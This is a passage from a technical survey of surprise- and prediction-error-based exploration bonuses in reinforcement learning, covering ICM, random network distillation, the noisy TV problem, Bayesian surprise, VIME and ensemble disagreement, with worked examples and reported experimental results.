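The ideal bonus in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for a move from state s to state s′ is

log P(s′ | s, a) − log P_φ(s′ | s, a)

where P is the true transition probability and P_φ the agent's model. Surprisal is the second term alone, so its expected value includes the entropy of the transition as well as the model error.

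Dropping the first term does little harm while the entropy is small compared with the model error, and none if the entropy is the same for every state and action and all episodes have the same length. Otherwise, an agent with a perfect model would seek out the noisiest transitions. Achiam and Sastry accept this risk, arguing that the bonus is mostly useful long before the model is perfect. The noise should not matter as long as the agent finds the extrinsic reward before noise makes up most of the bonus.

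Their model predicts the next state as a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on the state and action. Negative surprisal would give the agent an incentive to die early, so in environments where it can die, they shift the bonuses to keep their average from falling below zero. They also scale the weight of the bonus by its average size in each batch of data.

The surprisal bonus was tested on five simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, such as swinging up a pole on a cart or steering a swimming robot towards pellets, with ten runs each. The agent did well on all five, whereas its median score without a bonus was zero on every task. A control bonus, the surprisal computed with an untrained model, was effectively random. It failed on most tasks but solved the easiest, in which a car has to climb a hill, so success on that task is not evidence that surprise helps.

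Surprisal also performed nearly as well as VIME, a method that estimates Bayesian surprise. Agents using surprisal learned faster on one task, had a lower median on another and reached about the same median on the hardest, where the VIME curve came from only two runs. In a speed test, 15 rounds of training took 3 minutes 23 seconds with surprisal, 6 minutes 21 seconds with VIME and 1 minute 51 seconds with no bonus. But all five tasks were deterministic, so they could not test what happens when the entropy term is large.

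### Predicting features that reveal the action

The choice of what to predict matters more when the agent's input is camera images. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No practical model can predict the position of every leaf, so an agent that predicts pixels would stay curious about the tree forever, even though the leaves don't affect it.

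Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) predicts learned features instead. It consists of three parts that train together:

- An encoder φ turns each observation sₜ into a vector of features φ(sₜ).
- An inverse model takes φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁) and infers which action aₜ the agent took between them.
- A forward model takes φ(sₜ) and aₜ and predicts φ(sₜ₊₁).

The reward is the forward model's squared error, times a constant:

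intrinsic reward = (η/2) · ‖predicted φ(sₜ₊₁) − actual φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The inverse model trains the encoder to represent whatever helps to infer the agent's action. Moving leaves do not help to infer whether the agent turned left, so the inverse model does not train the encoder to represent them. The inverse model also prevents a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every observation to the same vector, which would make the forward error zero if the encoder were trained on that error alone.

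The remaining reward is the error in predicting the features, which includes any randomness in the effects of the agent's own actions. The encoder has no incentive to represent noise, but *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) objects that the features may still encode uncontrollable noise, which keeps the reward high. The encoder can also leave out too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted it to keep things that the agent cannot control but that affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. Yet the vehicle's position may not help at all to infer the agent's last action.

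In the main test of the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), an agent saw images from the 3-D game Doom and had to find a vest on a map of nine rooms. From a start 270 steps away, the ICM agent solved the task and the agent without a bonus failed. From 350 steps away, the ICM agent succeeded in two of three runs (reported as 66%), while the agent without a bonus and one that predicted pixels failed in all three. When white noise filled 40% of the image, the ICM agent still reached the vest from the nearer start, but the pixel-predicting agent did much worse. An agent given random numbers as a bonus never reached the vest.

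The team also trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward. The agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, although it received no separate reward for doing so. It got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through the level, because jumping across requires a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Since it never got across, it received no information that the level continued beyond the pit.

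A policy trained on curiosity can get worse when the reward runs out, as happened later in the experiment. The policy from the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. After 1.5 million more steps of curiosity training there, the average fell to 97.5. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a difficult spot and already predicted everything before it, so it had almost no reward left to train on and the policy slowly degraded.

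### Predicting a fixed random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* lists four reasons a prediction error can be high: the predictor has seen few similar examples, the outcome is random, the predictor lacks the information or capacity it needs, or training has failed to find the best predictor. Only the first makes the error useful as an exploration bonus. Random network distillation (RND) avoids the second and third by changing what the agent predicts.

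A target network with fixed random weights turns each observation x into a vector f(x). A second network, the predictor f̂, trains to reproduce that vector on the observations the agent encounters. The reward is

intrinsic reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target is a deterministic function of x, so a suitably designed predictor could in principle match it exactly. The remaining error comes from unfamiliar observations and imperfect training.

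RND does not predict what will happen next, so in the terms used here it measures novelty, not surprise. If an agent drops a ball and the ball flies up to a shelf where the agent has often seen it, the event has high surprisal but earns almost no RND reward. RND is closer to bonuses based on visit counts. A count has a clear meaning, but *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) objects that the RND reward is a distance with no natural scale. How fast the reward shrinks with repeated visits depends on the network and its training.

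The predictor might learn to match the target even on observations it had never seen, in which case nothing would look new. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros and added varying numbers of another digit. The error on unseen examples of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose, as a measure of novelty should. The method's inputs need careful scaling because the target network cannot adapt to their scale. Without this scaling, the target's output may hardly vary between observations.

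They then ran RND on six Atari games with sparse rewards and compared it with a version that differed only in the prediction task. In that version, the predictor received the current observation and action and predicted the random features of the next observation. The table gives mean scores at the end of training.

| Game | RND | Error in predicting the next observation | No bonus | Average human |
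|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

RND became famous for its result on Montezuma's Revenge. As far as Burda and colleagues knew, it was the first method to beat the average human score on the game without using demonstrations or the game's internal state. In one run, the agent visited all 24 rooms, completed the first level and scored 17,500. Even with no extrinsic reward, RND agents consistently found more than half of the rooms.

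The forward-prediction agent scored only 400 because it kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could never predict which room it would be in next. It kept receiving a bonus for these prediction errors, which made it perform worse than an agent with no bonus.

The scores warrant some caution, partly because most runs used 1.97 billion frames, about ten times as many as the earlier comparison of bonuses, in which the best method scored 5,000. Results on this game also vary widely between runs, because a single early choice, such as leaving the first room to the left or right, can decide the outcome. When the team repeated one setting with ten runs instead of five, the average score changed greatly, though an older version of the code may have contributed.

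RND did not solve the game's main puzzle either. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key can open any door but works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys and pass up the immediate reward for using them earlier. It managed this only rarely, by luck. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not long-term plans.

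### Fifty-four environments without a score

Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. Each agent's reward was its squared error in predicting features of the next observation. In these runs, the agents saw neither the score nor a signal that a game had ended. The researchers used the games' scores only to evaluate the agents afterwards. Most results are averages of three runs.

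*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* compared four kinds of features on eight Atari games and Mario: raw pixels, features from an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it), features from an inverse model, as in ICM, and features from a random network that never changed. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every game, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. Autoencoder features did fairly well but were unstable. Across 48 Atari games, agents with inverse-model features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse-model features beat random ones in 55% of games, little better than an even split.

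The random features probably worked so well because they gave the forward model a fixed target, and because Atari images are simple. They transferred less well to new levels than the inverse-model features did. After training on the first Mario level, agents with either kind of features explored the second level faster than agents that started from scratch. On a third level, which had a night-time colour scheme, only the inverse-model features helped.

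In Mario, the agent did much better with 2,048 parallel copies of the game than with 128. It reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In two-player Pong, one network controlled both paddles, and the rallies eventually grew so long that the emulator broke down and began to cycle through background colours. In Pong against the computer, episodes also grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces instead of points.

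The study did not find agents stuck on noise in the games, but learning slowed drastically when the researchers put a television with random channels in a maze.

### Are games too kind to curiosity?

Burda and colleagues caution that the high game scores in their results may reflect the game designer's work as much as the agent's. People design games so that players keep meeting new things as they make progress, and the score usually rises along the way. The agent's success may therefore not carry over to tasks that nobody designed to hold a player's interest.

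Breakout illustrates the objection. Each hit earns points and also makes the pattern of bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Losing all lives restores the original wall, which the agent already predicts well. An agent that seeks prediction error therefore behaves nearly the same as one that seeks points. In games where the two goals lead to different behaviour, such as Pong, the curious agent scores poorly. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, it could do worse than a random agent.

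Outside games, failure can produce a high prediction-error reward. A game sends the player back to a familiar start, but a robot that falls down the stairs makes many observations it has never made before. Similarly, once the RND agent had collected the rewards it could get reliably in Montezuma's Revenge, it spent its time jumping over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states keep a high reward because they are rare in the agent's experience.

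The objection is weaker against results that measure exploration directly, such as the number of rooms an agent finds. That number does not depend on where the designer put the points, although the designer also decided that keys and doors lead to new rooms. The Doom maze and the control tasks of Achiam and Sastry also gave no points along the way, but they were small, and the researchers knew that exploring would lead to the goal. The evidence supports prediction error as a way to reach states that random actions would miss. It is much weaker evidence that those states will contain useful rewards, which depends on the task.

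### Prediction error in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often use ICM and RND as baselines. *TABX* (2026), a simulator of battles between teams of agents, includes RND to represent exploration methods. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compares RND with reward functions written by a language model, because RND requires no knowledge of the task.

The ranking of these methods varies between comparisons. *ARM-FM* (2025) tested them in small grid worlds where the agent must find a key and open a door. ICM consistently beat both RND and a bonus based on disagreement between several models. This order differs from the Atari results, perhaps because the grid worlds have predictable dynamics and lack the randomness that trapped the forward-prediction agent in Montezuma's Revenge.

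Differences in implementation also make results hard to compare. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares several of these rewards, but its version of RND uses a single value estimate, stops the intrinsic return at the end of each episode and normalises the reward differently from the original. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that seemingly small choices in the random network and its training can have a substantial effect. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), performance is highly sensitive to the weight on the intrinsic reward, and the best weight changes with the environment and the phase of training.

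*Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its own bonus into the standard RND set-up, gives every method's bonus the same weight of 0.5, and runs 32 seeds. This is a clear improvement on the three runs used in the 2017 and 2018 papers. However, an equal weight does not guarantee a fair comparison, because two bonuses can have very different sizes unless the experimenter normalises them in the same way.

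Other work uses prediction error as one part of a larger system. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) computes a robot's curiosity from the errors of both its vision model and its world model. In *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026), RND starts exploration during a 50,000-step warm-up, and another signal then gradually replaces it.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) turns the prediction-error bonus into a penalty. When a system scores several answers from a language model and picks the highest, an unusual answer may win because the scoring model gives it too high a score. The method treats a high prediction error as a sign that an answer is unfamiliar and lowers its score. Researchers disagree about how reliably such errors detect unfamiliar inputs, but the paper reports that the approach can work for language models.

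Raw prediction error, used as a reward, still has the weakness that Schmidhuber described in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested this reward on a grid where some cells were random and others predictable. By the end of training, the agent's model was no better on the predictable cells than an untrained model.

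## Noise that cannot be learned, and other ways surprise-seeking fails

Expected surprisal is the entropy of the outcome plus the model's error, and learning removes only the error. Even with a perfect model, an agent therefore still receives an expected reward equal to the entropy of the outcome each time it repeats an action. The reward fades to zero only if the outcome is certain. Once an agent has learned its surroundings, the most random actions bring the highest expected reward, which is known as the noisy TV problem.

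### What a random source is worth

A source with entropy H that the agent can use at every step has a return of

H + γH + γ²H + … = H / (1 − γ)

In the four-button example, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. Button B, the fair coin, yields 1 bit per press, so pressing it forever earns a discounted total of 10 bits. Button C, with its fixed wiring, yields 1 bit on the first press and nothing afterwards. An agent that presses C once and then B forever earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 bits, so it gains nothing by trying C. Button D can't do better than B either, because an event with two outcomes has an entropy of at most 1 bit.

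Suppose B is instead a screen that shows one of 16 equally likely images at each press. Every image has a surprisal of 4 bits, and watching forever earns 40 bits. Pressing C once and then watching the screen forever earns 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37 bits, so the agent starts with the screen. It faces the same comparison at every later step, so it never learns how C works, although one press would be enough.

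A more patient agent makes the same choice, because pressing C replaces a 4-bit image with a 1-bit lamp, which lowers the return by 3 bits at any discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the return is 400 bits without pressing C and 397 bits with it.

A higher discount factor γ does help if the agent has to walk to something new. Suppose ten unsurprising steps separate the screen from an unexplored room. With γ = 0.9, the agent should leave only if the return from the room onwards exceeds 40/0.9¹⁰, or about 115 bits, which requires about 11.5 bits per step. With γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to about 4.4 bits per step.

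Although the agent does what it is rewarded for, *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives a reason to count this as a failure. It defines the value of information as the increase in the return that an optimally exploring agent can expect from its current physical state because of what it has observed so far. Watching a random screen has no such value, because no image helps the agent earn more later. Searching part of a maze does have value, even if that part is empty, because it leaves a smaller area to search. Prediction error can be high in both cases. By this standard, learning C's wiring also has no value unless some task depends on it, but an agent that explores before it knows its task can't rule out such a task.

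### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues implemented the thought experiment as a nine-room 3-D maze in the Unity game engine. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent did not find the goal in any trial without a curiosity bonus, but with one it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

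The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. They tested two kinds of prediction error, one using features from an inverse model, as in ICM, and the other using features from a fixed random network. The television drastically slowed learning with both.

Random features respond to whatever is on the screen, so their failure is easy to explain. Inverse-model features can ignore leaves in the wind, but training the inverse model favours features that represent the television, because a new picture on the screen is good evidence that the agent has just changed the channel.

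When the runs were long enough, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, after a long delay caused by the television. The calculation with the buttons doesn't rule this out, since it assumes an agent that compares all its options correctly and has no extrinsic reward. An agent in training acts partly at random, so it can reach the goal by chance, and the extrinsic reward there doesn't fade with repetition.

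### Which noise catches which agent

Whether an agent gets stuck on a random source depends mainly on whether the agent's actions control the source and whether the source's images repeat. The table shows the expected results for three designs.

| Source | Error in predicting pixels | Error in predicting inverse-model features | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that is always present | Caught if the agent can choose to look at it | Mostly escapes | Caught while the images look new |
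| Noise switched on by an action | Caught | Caught | Depends on the number of images |
| A few images in random order | Caught | Caught if an action changes the image | Escapes once the images are familiar |
| An endless supply of new images | Caught | Caught if an action changes the image | Caught |
| A deterministic sequence too complex for the model | Caught | Caught if an action drives the sequence | Escapes if the images recur |

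Noise that is equally strong everywhere adds the same amount to the reward for every action, so it doesn't draw the agent anywhere. It can still obscure the useful part of the reward, as may have happened to the pixel-predicting agent in the noisy Doom maze. Noise in one place is more harmful because it can attract the agent. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* used a maze of three rooms in which one wall of the middle room showed random pixels. All the earlier methods in the comparison explored less than in the maze without the noise, and they did even worse when one of the agent's own actions triggered it.

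In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) tested noise of this second kind in small grid worlds with four or six rooms. An otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. Without the noise, an agent rewarded for prediction error visited more states than an agent with no bonus, but the number it visited fell sharply when the noise was added.

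*Beyond Noisy-TVs* ran a similar test on a task where a car must climb a hill. It divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. When an extra action produced random observations, the share of regions visited fell from 90.9% to 12.8% with inverse-model features and from 45.5% to 28.0% with RND. Part of the drop occurred because the noisy action also froze the car, so even an agent that got no reward from noise would have wasted some steps. The results come from only five runs per method.

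The number of images matters most for RND. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) describes a remote control that shows a random image from a fixed set at each press. With four equally likely images, even a perfect forecast leaves 2 bits of surprisal per press, so an agent rewarded for surprisal keeps earning a bonus. RND's predictor soon learns all four images, so its bonus fades. If the images always came in the same order, a forecast model could learn the order, and both bonuses would fade.

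A large supply of images removes RND's advantage, because the agent keeps seeing unfamiliar images, which keep the RND bonus high. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of tens of thousands of small pictures. RND and inverse-model features both did better than pixel prediction without this action, but both were vulnerable when it was available.

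A source can have the same effect without being random if the model lacks the information or capacity to predict it. Suppose a screen shows the output of a pseudo-random number generator, which is fully determined by the generator's rule and starting value. For anyone who knows both, the entropy of the next image is zero. A small network that sees only the images can't reduce its surprisal, even though all of it is model error.

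### Is real noise small or avoidable?

One could object that most real noise is faint or easy to avoid, and that these experiments are weak evidence about ordinary environments. This objection has some support. Burda and colleagues had to build the television because they hadn't seen the problem in their games. The traps in the later tests were also deliberate, and their noise replaced half or all of the observation.

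Agents have also got stuck on noise that wasn't meant to trap them. In experiments by Burda and colleagues, some actions were repeated at random, a standard way to keep agents from memorising a game. This trapped the forward-prediction agent between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and they saw similar behaviour in Pitfall! and Private Eye.

Savinov and colleagues found another case in DMLab, a set of simulated 3-D mazes. They used its standard nine actions, one of which fires a weapon. In the harder mazes, the ICM agent learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. In a maze without any task reward, its coverage score averaged 72 over 30 runs, while the same learning algorithm with no reward at all averaged 191.

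Removing the fire action didn't solve the problem, as ICM then scored 87, against 217 for the learner without a reward. After watching videos of the agents, Savinov and colleagues suggested that ICM stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view the most. ICM did less damage when there was a goal to find. In the two hardest mazes, it scored slightly higher than the learner without a bonus, at 11.2 against 8.6 in one and 2.7 against 1.5 in the other, but far lower than the method Savinov and colleagues proposed.

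An agent's score can rise even when it is caught in a trap. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. Each time the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks appear in new places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent with inverse-model features kept leaving and re-entering while dropping dynamite, since it could predict neither the explosions nor the banks' new positions. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared right on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. Researchers who measured only the score would have counted this as good exploration, which weakens the evidence from games in which researchers noticed no problem.

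The reply holds for faint noise that is the same everywhere. It fails for noise that an agent can avoid, because the agent can also seek that noise out, and training reinforces whatever actions raise the reward. The danger is greatest when a single easy action, such as firing a weapon, produces a large unpredictable change.

### Failures that need no noise

Even in a fully predictable environment, the bonus can run out before the agent has solved its task. This happened to the Mario agent, which couldn't get past a difficult spot on the third level. In DMLab, ICM's coverage rose to a sharp peak and then declined. Savinov and colleagues worry that in a real task the peak could pass before the agent finds its first extrinsic reward, so each game would need careful tuning. The Mario case is clearer evidence, because firing and wall textures contributed to the decline in DMLab.

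An agent can also abandon a region it has only half explored. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call this detachment and describe an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, strays into the eastern one, and stays there until it has used up the intrinsic reward. The far half of the western maze is unexplored, but the path to it no longer brings any reward, and the agent has probably forgotten the way while training in the eastern maze. Aubret and colleagues likewise attribute detachment to a distant intrinsic reward combined with forgetting. *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that extrinsic rewards can also cause detachment by drawing an agent away from places it has hardly visited.

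Distance makes returning harder in two ways. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 200-step path is discounted to 13% of its value. If one action in a hundred is random and any random action ruins the attempt, the agent also completes the path just 13% of the time. Ecoffet and colleagues call this second problem derailment.

Their algorithm, Go-Explore, stores the states it has reached, returns to one without exploring on the way, and explores from there. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 43,763 points without game-specific knowledge, while the best earlier agents with intrinsic rewards averaged about 11,500. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Go-Explore trained on a deterministic version of the game in which it could restore saved states directly, which would have helped even if detachment were rare. Ecoffet and colleagues offer detachment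 and derailment only as a hypothesis about why earlier agents did poorly.

A bonus that doesn't fade, whether for surprise or something else, can outweigh the task. Lidayan and colleagues gave a DQN agent 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 at every pull. They added a bonus for varied actions rather than surprising observations, equal to ten times the entropy of the agent's last ten pulls. Pulling ten different levers in a row brings a bonus of about 23 (with natural logarithms), more than twice the reward from the right lever. The agent found the right lever but kept switching between it and wrong ones. When the bonus instead depended on how many different levers the agent had tried so far, it settled at a constant, and the agent learned to pull the right lever every time.

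When an episode ends can also change what the agent learns. Suppose that reaching a goal brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other step brings a leftover bonus of 0.05. With γ = 0.99, staying away from the goal is worth up to 5, so the agent earns more by stopping short of it. Lidayan and colleagues observed this behaviour on the hill-climbing task, with a bonus for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley. The bonus helped the car climb higher early in training, but the agent later learned to avoid the goal because reaching it would have ended the bonuses.

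A bonus that can be negative creates the opposite incentive, to end the episode early. Savinov and colleagues compare each observation with the agent's memory and use the bonus

b = α(β − C)

where C, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the agent could reach the observation from those it remembers, α sets the scale, and β sets the sign (it isn't the weight on the intrinsic reward here). With β = 0.5, familiar observations bring a penalty, which works well if all episodes have the same length. For episodes of varying length they prefer β = 1, which keeps the bonus from falling below zero.

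A novelty bonus can also attract an agent to danger, as it may have done when RND agents kept playing with skulls and laser gates. If a hazard kills the agent within two steps but a safe corridor occupies it for a hundred, a visit to the corridor gives the predictor fifty times as many observations to train on as a visit to the hazard. The bonus at the hazard therefore fades much more slowly. Burda and colleagues tracked the RND bonus through one episode of Montezuma's Revenge and numbered 21 moments, of which four were lost lives and eight were narrow escapes from an enemy.

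## Bayesian surprise and information gain

An agent that keeps explicit beliefs can measure how far an observation moves them, instead of how unlikely the observation was. Let θ stand for the facts the agent doesn't know, such as the wiring of button C or the bias of button D's coin. The agent holds the belief p(θ) before it observes o, and Bayes' rule turns this into the belief p(θ|o) afterwards. The Bayesian surprise of o is the KL divergence of the new belief from the old one:

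Bayesian surprise(o) = D( p(θ|o) ‖ p(θ) )

Pierre Baldi introduced Bayesian surprise in 2002, and in 2005 he and Laurent Itti applied it to human attention. It is zero whenever an observation leaves the belief unchanged, however improbable that observation is.

### Why known noise earns nothing

Under Bayes' rule, the belief in each value of θ changes by the factor q(o|θ)/q(o), where q(o|θ) is the probability of o for someone who knows θ. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the new belief gives

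Bayesian surprise(o) = −log q(o) − average of [−log q(o|θ)]

The first term is the agent's surprisal. The second is the surprisal that o would still have for someone who knew the facts, averaged over the agent's updated beliefs about them. Bayesian surprise is therefore the agent's surprisal minus its estimate of the part due to noise.

Heads on button B has a surprisal of 1 bit. The second term is also 1 bit because the agent already knows that the coin is fair, so the difference is zero on every press. For button C, someone who knew the wiring would have had no surprisal, so the difference is 1 bit on the first press and zero on later presses.

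Button D falls in between. After one head, the agent's belief about the coin's probability of heads, θ, changes from uniform to the density 2θ. The average of −log₂ θ under the new belief is 0.721 bits. Subtracting this from the head's surprisal of 1 bit gives a Bayesian surprise of 0.279 bits. On the second press, Bayesian surprise is 0.104 bits if the coin lands heads again and 0.383 bits if it lands tails. The agent gives these outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so its expected Bayesian surprise is 0.197 bits.

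| Button | Surprisal, first press | Bayesian surprise, first press | Expected Bayesian surprise, second press |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always lights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: known fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: fixed wiring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D: coin of unknown bias | 1 | 0.279 | 0.197 |

The reward from D never stops entirely, but it shrinks quickly. Ten presses bring an expected total of 1.23 bits, and a hundred bring 2.74. An agent with this reward presses C once, then studies D, and has no reason to press B. It also gets no reward from the screen with 16 equally likely images, which the surprisal-seeking agent never left.

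### Information gain

Before acting, an agent can only work out the Bayesian surprise it expects. Averaging over the possible observations, with the probabilities of the agent's own forecast, gives

Σ q(o) D( p(θ|o) ‖ p(θ) ) = Σ p(θ, o) log [ p(θ, o) / (p(θ) q(o)) ] = I(θ; o)

where the last sum runs over both θ and o. This is the mutual information between the unknown facts and the outcome. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 as a measure of the information that an experiment provides, and it is usually called information gain.

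Mutual information is symmetric, so it can be written in two ways. H(θ) − H(θ|o) is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about θ, and H(o) − H(o|θ) is the expected surprisal minus the expected noise. The agent cannot compute its true model error, but it can estimate it with information gain, which is the model error it would have under each possible θ, averaged over its belief about θ.

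Bayesian surprise and the fall in entropy are equal on average, but they can differ for a single observation. When the door sensor's reading of "shut" moved an agent from 90% confidence to even odds, its Bayesian surprise was 0.74 bits, but its entropy rose, so a reward for reduced entropy would have been negative.

### Two directions

The order of the two beliefs in the divergence varies between papers. Modirshanechi and colleagues define Bayesian surprise as D(old ‖ new), while VIME and AutoDiscovery, the two systems described below, use D(new ‖ old).

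The two directions of the divergence can give very different values. When the agent learns button C's wiring, it rules out a possibility to which it had given a probability of one half, so D(old ‖ new) is infinite. For the first press of button D, D(old ‖ new) is 0.443 bits, while D(new ‖ old) is 0.279 bits. Only D(new ‖ old) has mutual information as its expected value.

For small updates, the two directions give nearly the same value. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, derived D(old ‖ new) from a different idea, rewarding an agent for compressing its history better, which is a form of learning progress. They tried both versions and noticed no significant difference.

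### Which facts the agent counts

Noise yields no information gain only if the agent already knows its distribution. Suppose the agent doesn't know how often each of the screen's 16 images appears and considers every set of frequencies equally plausible. The first image then yields 0.57 bits, about twice as much as the first press of D. The gain fades as the agent learns the frequencies, but a source with more possible images takes longer to learn and can occupy even a perfect Bayesian agent for a long time.

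The reward also depends on what the model treats as a fact. If the agent believes that someone secretly rewires button B at random before each press, it makes the same forecasts as it would for a fair coin. But each press reveals the current wiring and so earns 1 bit, indefinitely. Likewise, if "which picture is on the screen now" counts among the unknown facts, a noisy television provides new information endlessly. To avoid this, the agent has to limit θ to things that stay the same, such as the rules for how the environment changes state.

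A model that is too simple causes the opposite failure. Suppose a lamp alternates between on and off with each press, but the agent can only model it as a coin flip with an unknown bias. The agent's belief settles on a fair coin, and its Bayesian surprise falls toward zero. It then has no surprise to motivate further exploration, even though a slightly richer model would learn the pattern within a few presses.

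### VIME: a belief over network weights

Exact updates are easy for coins but impossible for large neural networks, because Bayes' rule requires an integral over every possible setting of the network's weights, θ. Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME) approximates these updates. Its forecast model is a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ instead of a single value. The means and standard deviations, together called φ, describe the agent's belief q(θ; φ) about how the environment works.

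The agent repeats these steps:

1. It acts, observes the next state and stores the transition.
2. For each transition, it works out how φ would change if it learned from that transition alone. The new φ minimises D(q(θ; φ) ‖ q(θ; φ_old)) minus the expected log-probability of the observed state. The first term keeps the belief near the old one, and the second pulls it towards weights that predict what happened.
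3. The intrinsic reward is the divergence of this hypothetical belief from the old one, divided by the typical (median) divergence in recent trajectories.
4. The policy trains on the extrinsic reward plus η times this intrinsic reward. The network itself trains at intervals on random samples of stored transitions.

Solving step 2 fully for every transition would be slow, so VIME takes a single step that accounts for the curvature of the divergence. The reward then has a simple form. A weight's mean contributes about

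½ λ² σ² g²

where g is the gradient of the loss in step 2 with respect to that mean, and λ is the step size. A weight adds a lot to the reward when the observation pushes hard on it and the network is still unsure of its value. As the network learns, σ shrinks, and the same push earns less.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three simulated control tasks in which the only reward was a single point for success, such as getting a car out of a valley. An agent that explored by adding random noise to its actions almost never reached the goal, while VIME did much better. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) kept the method for learning the policy and replaced only the network's approximate distribution over weights with a more accurate one, which made exploration considerably more efficient on all three tasks.

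VIME can still reward noise in at least two ways. One occurs when its network assumes less noise than there is. If an agent estimates the mean of a noisy reading and assumes a noise variance of s², the nth reading gives it a reward of about e²/(2ns²) nats, where e is the prediction error. If the true standard deviation of the noise is ten times what the agent assumes, the average e² is a hundred times what the agent expects, and so is the average reward.

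Houthooft and colleagues also divide each divergence by the recent median. They argue that this does no harm, because the divergences stop varying once the model has learned everything. But in the example of the noisy reading, the reward and its median both shrink in proportion to 1/n, so their ratio doesn't shrink. With Gaussian noise, it stays at about 2.2 on average. The scaling keeps the bonus at a useful size early in training, but it removes part of the fading that makes Bayesian surprise attractive.

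### Disagreement among predictors

Houthooft and colleagues note that a Bayesian neural network amounts to an infinite collection of ordinary networks, each weighted by its plausibility. A cheaper method trains a handful of ordinary networks and measures how much they disagree. Deepak Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta proposed this as an exploration reward in 2019. Each of K networks starts from different random weights, trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience, and predicts features of the next observation. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

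intrinsic reward = (1/K) Σ ‖f_k − f̄‖²

where f_k is the prediction of network k and f̄ is the average prediction. The observation that actually arrives plays no part in the formula, so the agent can compute the reward before it acts.

For the ball that always rolls to −1 or +1, every network eventually predicts the average, 0. The reward is then zero because their predictions are the same, even though they are all wrong. An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep rolling the ball.

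The variance only roughly approximates information gain. If the predictions have a Gaussian spread around their average with variance v, and the outcome has Gaussian noise with variance s², the information gain is ½ log₂(1 + v/s²). When v is 4, the disagreement reward is 4 whatever the noise, but the information gain is 1.16 bits when s² is 1 and only 0.03 bits when s² is 100, because a single noisy observation provides little evidence about which prediction is right.

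An agent rewarded for disagreement among its networks favours noisy places for longer than it should. After n visits, networks that have each seen different samples disagree with a variance of about s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is ten times as strong, the agent needs a hundred times as many visits to reduce the disagreement to the same level. The information gain from one more visit is about ½ log₂(1 + 1/n) bits, regardless of the strength of the noise.

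Networks of the same design may also all be unable to represent a pattern. If they settle on the same wrong prediction, the reward disappears even though the agent hasn't learned the pattern, and if they settle on different wrong predictions, the reward never disappears.

### Pseudo-counts

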